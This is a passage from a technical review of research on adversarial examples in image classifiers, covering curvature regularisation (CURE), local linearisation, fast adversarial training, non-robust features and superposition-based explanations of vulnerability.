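| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet | Attacked, ResNet-18 | Attacked, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

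Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the two methods comparable, which slightly overstates CURE's performance. CURE achieved about five-sixths of the gain from adversarial training on the smaller network and nine-tenths on the larger one. They suggested that the gap might exist because adversarial training has higher-order effects that their quadratic analysis misses, or because they had chosen poor settings for CURE.

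Many defences of the time only masked the gradient, making it useless to an attacker while leaving adversarial examples close by. The group checked the WideResNet for this in several ways. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that works without the network's gradients, left accuracy at 44.5%. On 1,000 images, SPSA and PGD also found perturbations of similar strength in all but a few cases. If CURE had only masked the gradient, SPSA should have done clearly better than PGD.

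The robustness therefore appears to be real, but the experiment does not show that lower curvature alone produced it. Halving a network's gradients everywhere also cuts the CURE penalty to a quarter, and according to the theorem, smaller gradients increase robustness too.

### Which claim the result contradicts

The 2018 paper presents its findings as the opposite of Goodfellow's view that networks are "too linear". The findings mainly contradict one of the three claims under that name, the remedy claim that more nonlinear models would resist adversarial examples better. Near the data, more robust networks were more linear, and training a network to be more linear made it more robust. The findings weaken but do not refute the near-linearity claim, because ordinary networks were less linear than robust ones. They do not affect the linear-model claim.

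The claim that nonlinearity is a remedy for adversarial examples fails only for nonlinearity close to the images. A classifier can be almost linear around every image and still follow a complicated rule across the whole input space. CURE restricts nonlinearity only near the images, so it is compatible with the 2015 result that a more flexible classifier can be more robust.

Goodfellow and co-authors argued about the linearity of a model's score, whereas the curvature profile describes the loss. Take a logistic classifier with score w·x that gives the correct label a probability of p. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its loss with respect to x is p(1 − p)‖w‖². A linear classifier with large weights can therefore have a highly curved loss, and at a given confidence, flattening the loss requires shrinking the weights. Tanay and Griffin used the same kind of regularisation to reduce the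 tilt of their boundaries. The gap between FGSM and PGD is better evidence of nonlinearity in the network itself, because one FGSM step finds the worst perturbation for a two-class linear score, however curved the loss.

The group later moved closer to Goodfellow's position. In the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe networks as "approximately locally linear", because the smallest adversarial perturbation mostly points along the gradient. They say this explains why attacks using only the gradient succeed so often. They add that networks are not completely linear, and they connect the few highly curved directions with universal perturbations.

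They also note that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary, whatever its shape, so curved boundaries are not generally easier to attack than flat ones. In trained networks, the curved directions only seem to coincide with the vulnerable ones. This position is more cautious than the 2017 statement that curvature causes the vulnerability, and it is consistent with the 2018 theorem, which holds the loss and gradient at the image fixed but lets the distance to the boundary vary.

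Recent measurements support the correlation. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) developed a method that corrects errors in earlier estimates of boundary curvature. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so in the directions an attacker would use than in random ones. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy on clean images. In ordinary networks, the boundary near an image bowed away from it on average, which agrees with the group's 2017 measurements. A boundary that bows away is no closer than a flat one at the same minimum distance, so this finding supports the survey's caution.

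Paiton and colleagues also looked for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary lies close to an image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so adversarial examples fill large connected areas around an image. This is further evidence against the 2013 proposal by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

### Local linearity and stronger attacks

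Alhussein Fawzi, by then at DeepMind, also worked on a method that penalises departures from linearity over the whole range of an attack. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, compared the actual loss with the straight-line prediction from the gradient at the image. They defined γ as the largest gap between the two anywhere within the size limit. For every perturbation δ within that limit,

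|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

The first term on the right depends on the slope and the second on the departure from linearity, much like g and ν in the 2018 theorem. The training penalty includes both terms.

For the usual classification losses, Qin and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the slope term that shrinks with γ, apart from an approximation error. This helps explain why training for a linear loss doesn't just produce a steep one, which would leave the network fragile. A network with a steep score would usually have a curved loss too, as the logistic classifier does. In experiments, penalising γ alone produced robust networks, but adding the slope term worked better on some data, especially ImageNet.

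On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, their best network kept 52.81% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training on the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 47.0% and 39.7% under a somewhat weaker attack. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, because it needed only two gradient steps per update, while adversarial training used 30. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where both methods kept only about 6% accuracy.

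CURE did less well in the same tests. The published network kept 37.57% accuracy under the strongest attack. But when Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule, it reached 45.43%, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training under the same conditions. So much of CURE's original shortfall seems to have come from how the group trained it.

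In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested 49 published networks with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning for a particular defence. Thirteen were more than 10 percentage points less robust than reported. CURE's robust accuracy fell by less than 3 points on each architecture, from 41.4% to 38.50% on the WideResNet and from 36.3% to 33.70% on ResNet-18. Qin and colleagues' network stayed at 52.84%. Networks trained for low curvature or local linearity lost much less of their reported robustness than many other defences did.

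Another laboratory at EPFL used local linearity to improve adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, studied why training against FGSM can suddenly stop working, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Their penalty, GradAlign, pushes the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point towards 1. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM training alone ended with 0.02% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Adding GradAlign raised this to 47.58%, close to the 50.04% from training against ten-step PGD.

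Aligned gradients are not enough for robustness, since a two-class linear classifier has a gradient cosine of 1 everywhere and can still be fragile. GradAlign helps because it keeps the one-step attack accurate, so training against FGSM also protects against stronger attacks. Adding the CURE penalty to FGSM training worked almost as well as GradAlign at 8/255, with 47.25% robust accuracy, but fell behind at 16/255, with 25.38% against GradAlign's 28.88%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did better because it depends only on the direction of the gradients, whereas CURE also depends on their size.

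Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen well above these figures. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues reported 71.07%, almost twice the accuracy of the best original CURE network under AutoAttack.

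## Experiments on the features that networks use

The proofs and curvature measurements describe how a network's output changes around an image. Starting in 2018, several groups studied which patterns in the image the network responds to. A discriminative feature is a pattern that helps tell the classes apart. It is also non-robust if a small perturbation can erase or reverse it. The brightness difference in the 2015 example of vertical and horizontal lines was an early case of a non-robust feature.

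### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features that do predict the label. To test this, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and labelled the image with the target. For example, a photograph of a dog, perturbed slightly so that the network classified it as a cat, was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

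| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The visible content of an image gives almost no information about its label when the targets are random, and it is misleading when they are fixed. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from what people see will call the dogs in the test set cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 correctly, where guessing would get 10%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

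Like the transfer results of 2013, this is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that deep networks are vulnerable because they overfit. Ilyas and colleagues also considered the linear explanation insufficient, because some adversarial examples violate local linearity and less linear classifiers are no more robust.

The two explanations are compatible, though, as their own theoretical model illustrates. The model has two classes with normally distributed inputs, and the best rule for telling them apart is linear. If the coordinates are independent, the rule weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose one coordinate averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are then 1 and 40. The second coordinate is a genuine pattern and the better predictor,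 right 98% of the time on its own compared with 84% for the first. But relying on it makes the linear classifier fragile, because lowering it by only 0.2 takes the average score of the positive class from 5 to −3.

A year earlier, Jetley, Lord and Torr had found in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) that networks are most vulnerable in the directions they use to classify. They used a method from Frossard's group to find the directions in which decision boundaries curve most. A fairly small number of these directions often held most of the information that a network needed, and the flattest directions contributed little. Adversarial perturbations lay largely in the same curved directions, as Frossard's group had already found.

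Discarding vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet photographs to 100 by 100 pixels and enlarging them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations made for AlexNet without this resizing now fooled it on only 41.65% of images. When the perturbations were made ten times as large, with a norm still only about 1.5% of an image's norm, they fooled it on 88.30%.

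They observed that, along many of the curved directions, moving an image either way raised the score of the same class. This counts against a purely linear response, in which the score would rise one way and fall the other.

### Where boundaries form

Frossard's group then measured the margin separately in different directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, began with synthetic data in 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes, and the other 99 held only random noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned the task perfectly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 in the space orthogonal to it, where a typical noise vector is about 10 long. So the network had placed its boundary across the useful direction, and changes in the other directions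 hardly affected its decisions.

For photographs, nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so the group used spatial frequencies instead. Low frequencies represent broad shapes and high ones represent fine detail. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high ones. To find out whether the data or the architecture caused this, the group swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The small margins moved to the high frequencies, though the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. On CIFAR-10, the margins were already fairly even across the spectrum, so the swap had little visible effect.

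In another experiment, the group removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. Networks trained on the filtered images became invariant to high frequencies, yet their accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3 percentage points. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it relied on high-frequency features even though networks can be almost as accurate without them.

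These results are consistent with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial perturbations follow discriminative features. They also show that the boundary forms close to the images in directions that hold a feature the network uses, and far from them in other directions. A large margin in a direction does not prove that the direction holds no information, because the network may not use every useful feature. The smallest margins on ImageNet are at low frequencies, so non-robust features need not be fine details.

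A second synthetic experiment tested which of two features a network uses. Along one direction, a small gap separated the classes. Along another, the classes alternated in stripes 10 units apart, which allowed a margin of 5 but required a nonlinear rule. When the gap was very small, the network used the stripes. Once the feature size that set the gap passed 0.5, the network switched abruptly to a straight boundary through the gap, although the stripes offered at least ten times the margin. Neither rule made errors on test data. The network was flexible enough to learn the robust rule, but training produced the fragile linear one, much as the theorems on gradient descent predict for simpler networks.

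Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think adversarial training works through this sensitivity, by moving the training images just enough to hide some features from the network. On all three image collections, it increased margins most at high frequencies. Yet on CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training had hardly any high-frequency content, so the network had stopped using features in directions in which the attack barely changed the images. Ilyas and colleagues had described adversarial training as preventing a network from relying on non-robust features, but their account did not predict this side effect.

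### How an easy feature can break FGSM training

In 2022 the group connected features with curvature in a joint study of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had linked it to a sharp rise in the network's nonlinearity, but the cause of that rise was unclear. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues proposed that the network learns a shortcut that makes the attack ineffective, then returns to using fragile features that are easy to learn.

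They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. The strength β was the change to each pixel, and ε was the size limit of the training attack. With ε at 4/255 or 6/255, FGSM training on the original images is stable. The added pattern changed this only when its strength was close to the attack size:

- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern and stayed about as robust as before.
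- When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.
- When β was much larger than ε, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification.

To see which features the networks used, the researchers tested them on images without patterns and on images with another class's pattern. They set β to 8/255 and ε to 6/255. Ordinary training produced a network that used only the patterns, while PGD training produced one that combined them with the original content of the images. FGSM training began like PGD training, but around the eighth pass through the data the network switched to using only the patterns.

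The curvature of the loss rose steeply under both kinds of adversarial training before that point. It then held steady under PGD training, but jumped under FGSM training and ended about 100 times higher. Because the loss was so curved, a single gradient step no longer found harmful perturbations, so training no longer penalised the fragile rule.

The researchers conjectured that the network becomes more curved because it has to combine the patterns with the other features. They tested this by removing the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, which made the images orthogonal to the patterns. Curvature then stayed low, and no combination of β and ε they tried caused a collapse. Unlike CURE, which lowers curvature directly, this experiment identifies a reason it arises.

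The evidence is weaker for catastrophic overfitting without an added pattern. On the original CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, curvature changed in the same way. Removing high frequencies from the images prevented the collapse and raised robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training. At 16/255, robust accuracy stayed at 0.0% even with the same filter, so high-frequency features can be only part of the cause.

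### Bugs and shortcuts

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. His attack was designed to make one network choose a wrong class while ten others trained on the same task still chose the right one. With changes of up to 8/255, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples.

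Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-label experiment with a fixed target for each class. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly. A network trained on his own examples classified 2.5% correctly. It gave the shifted label to 75.9% of the images, as it would if it had learned from the visible content alone.

He also built a task whose data has no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The linear rule is robust here and the fragility comes from a nonlinear network's overfitting, so the example also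 counts against the idea that more nonlinearity is a remedy.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing the bugs will not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. Their reading is fair, but it narrows the claim to the examples that ordinary attacks find. Non-robust features explain those, but other adversarial examples also exist.

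Another objection was that the second network might be copying the first, whose predictions determined the new labels. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the experiment works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying weights. It could only be copying features, which was their hypothesis. Nakkiran's examples support their reply, because the first network also predicted those labels, yet the second learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that the sceptics in this exchange replicated and largely extended the original findings.

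Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are outside supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make one set of images containing only the features an ordinary network uses and another containing only those an adversarially trained network uses. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of an image, by filling in hidden patches and by removing noise. For the last three, they used a simple linear classifier to test what the network had learned. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy for normal images and took the lowest of the four results as the score. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features, taken from the ordinary network, scored 0.307 and the robust ones 0.791.

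This shows that non-robust features are specialised, but it doesn't refute the 2019 result, which concerned supervised classification. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, non-robust features still scored 0.645 with labelled training, compared with 0.074 for matching altered copies. The features also came from a supervised network, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks trained in other ways have their own non-robust features. A second finding is a stronger challenge to Ilyas and colleagues, who had reported that ordinary training on the robust images produces a robust classifier. Li and colleagues found that this training gave limited robustness against AutoAttack, and that the other training methods gave hardly any.

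### Features that interfere with one another

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are not all perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading out feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. An ordinary image activates few features, so the sum stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the signs so that every term pushes the same way. This is the same arithmetic as in Goodfellow's dot product, with stored features in place of pixels.

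Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks trained to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. These networks store more features when each feature appears less often in the data. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

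Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18s that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. These worked better on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activity that varies in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as would be expected from interference, but FGSM attacks raised it only to 128.

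In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied a toy classifier with no nonlinear units. When its middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Adversarial examples appeared when the layer had fewer dimensions. The classifier is linear in both cases, so linearity alone does not make it vulnerable. They present this as a refinement of the linear explanation: linearity allows gradient attacks to work, and interference determines which directions are sensitive.

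PGD perturbations matched the ones their theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak confirmation, since the predicted perturbation for a linear network is the gradient that PGD follows. Their result on transfer is more informative. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks were forced into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

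They also trained vision transformers, another type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they compared the actual change in the scores of uninvolved classes with the change predicted from interference. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

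Stevinson and colleagues suggest that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerability, whereas Tanay and Griffin and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had linked stronger regularisation to greater robustness. The correlation can't settle this disagreement, because it measures how closely an attack follows the interference, not how small a successful attack can be. The drop to 0.16 is also evidence against superposition of the classes as a general explanation, though Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

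Ilyas and colleagues hold that whether a feature is robust depends on the data and on which perturbations the attacker may use. The main disagreement is that Stevinson and colleagues think it also depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and non-robust in another. The finding that "robust" images give little robustness under other training methods fits the second view better.

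In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two accounts. He proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces superposition. He used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

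The proposal is consistent with the finding in *Hold me tight!* that adversarial training hides features from a network, but the set-up nearly guaranteed the result. The attack was a tenth of the average input's length, typically about 1 or more, so it could overwhelm a weak feature, which never exceeded 0.2. The network also reconstructed its inputs instead of classifying them, so the weak features did not predict any label, unlike the non-robust features in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues.
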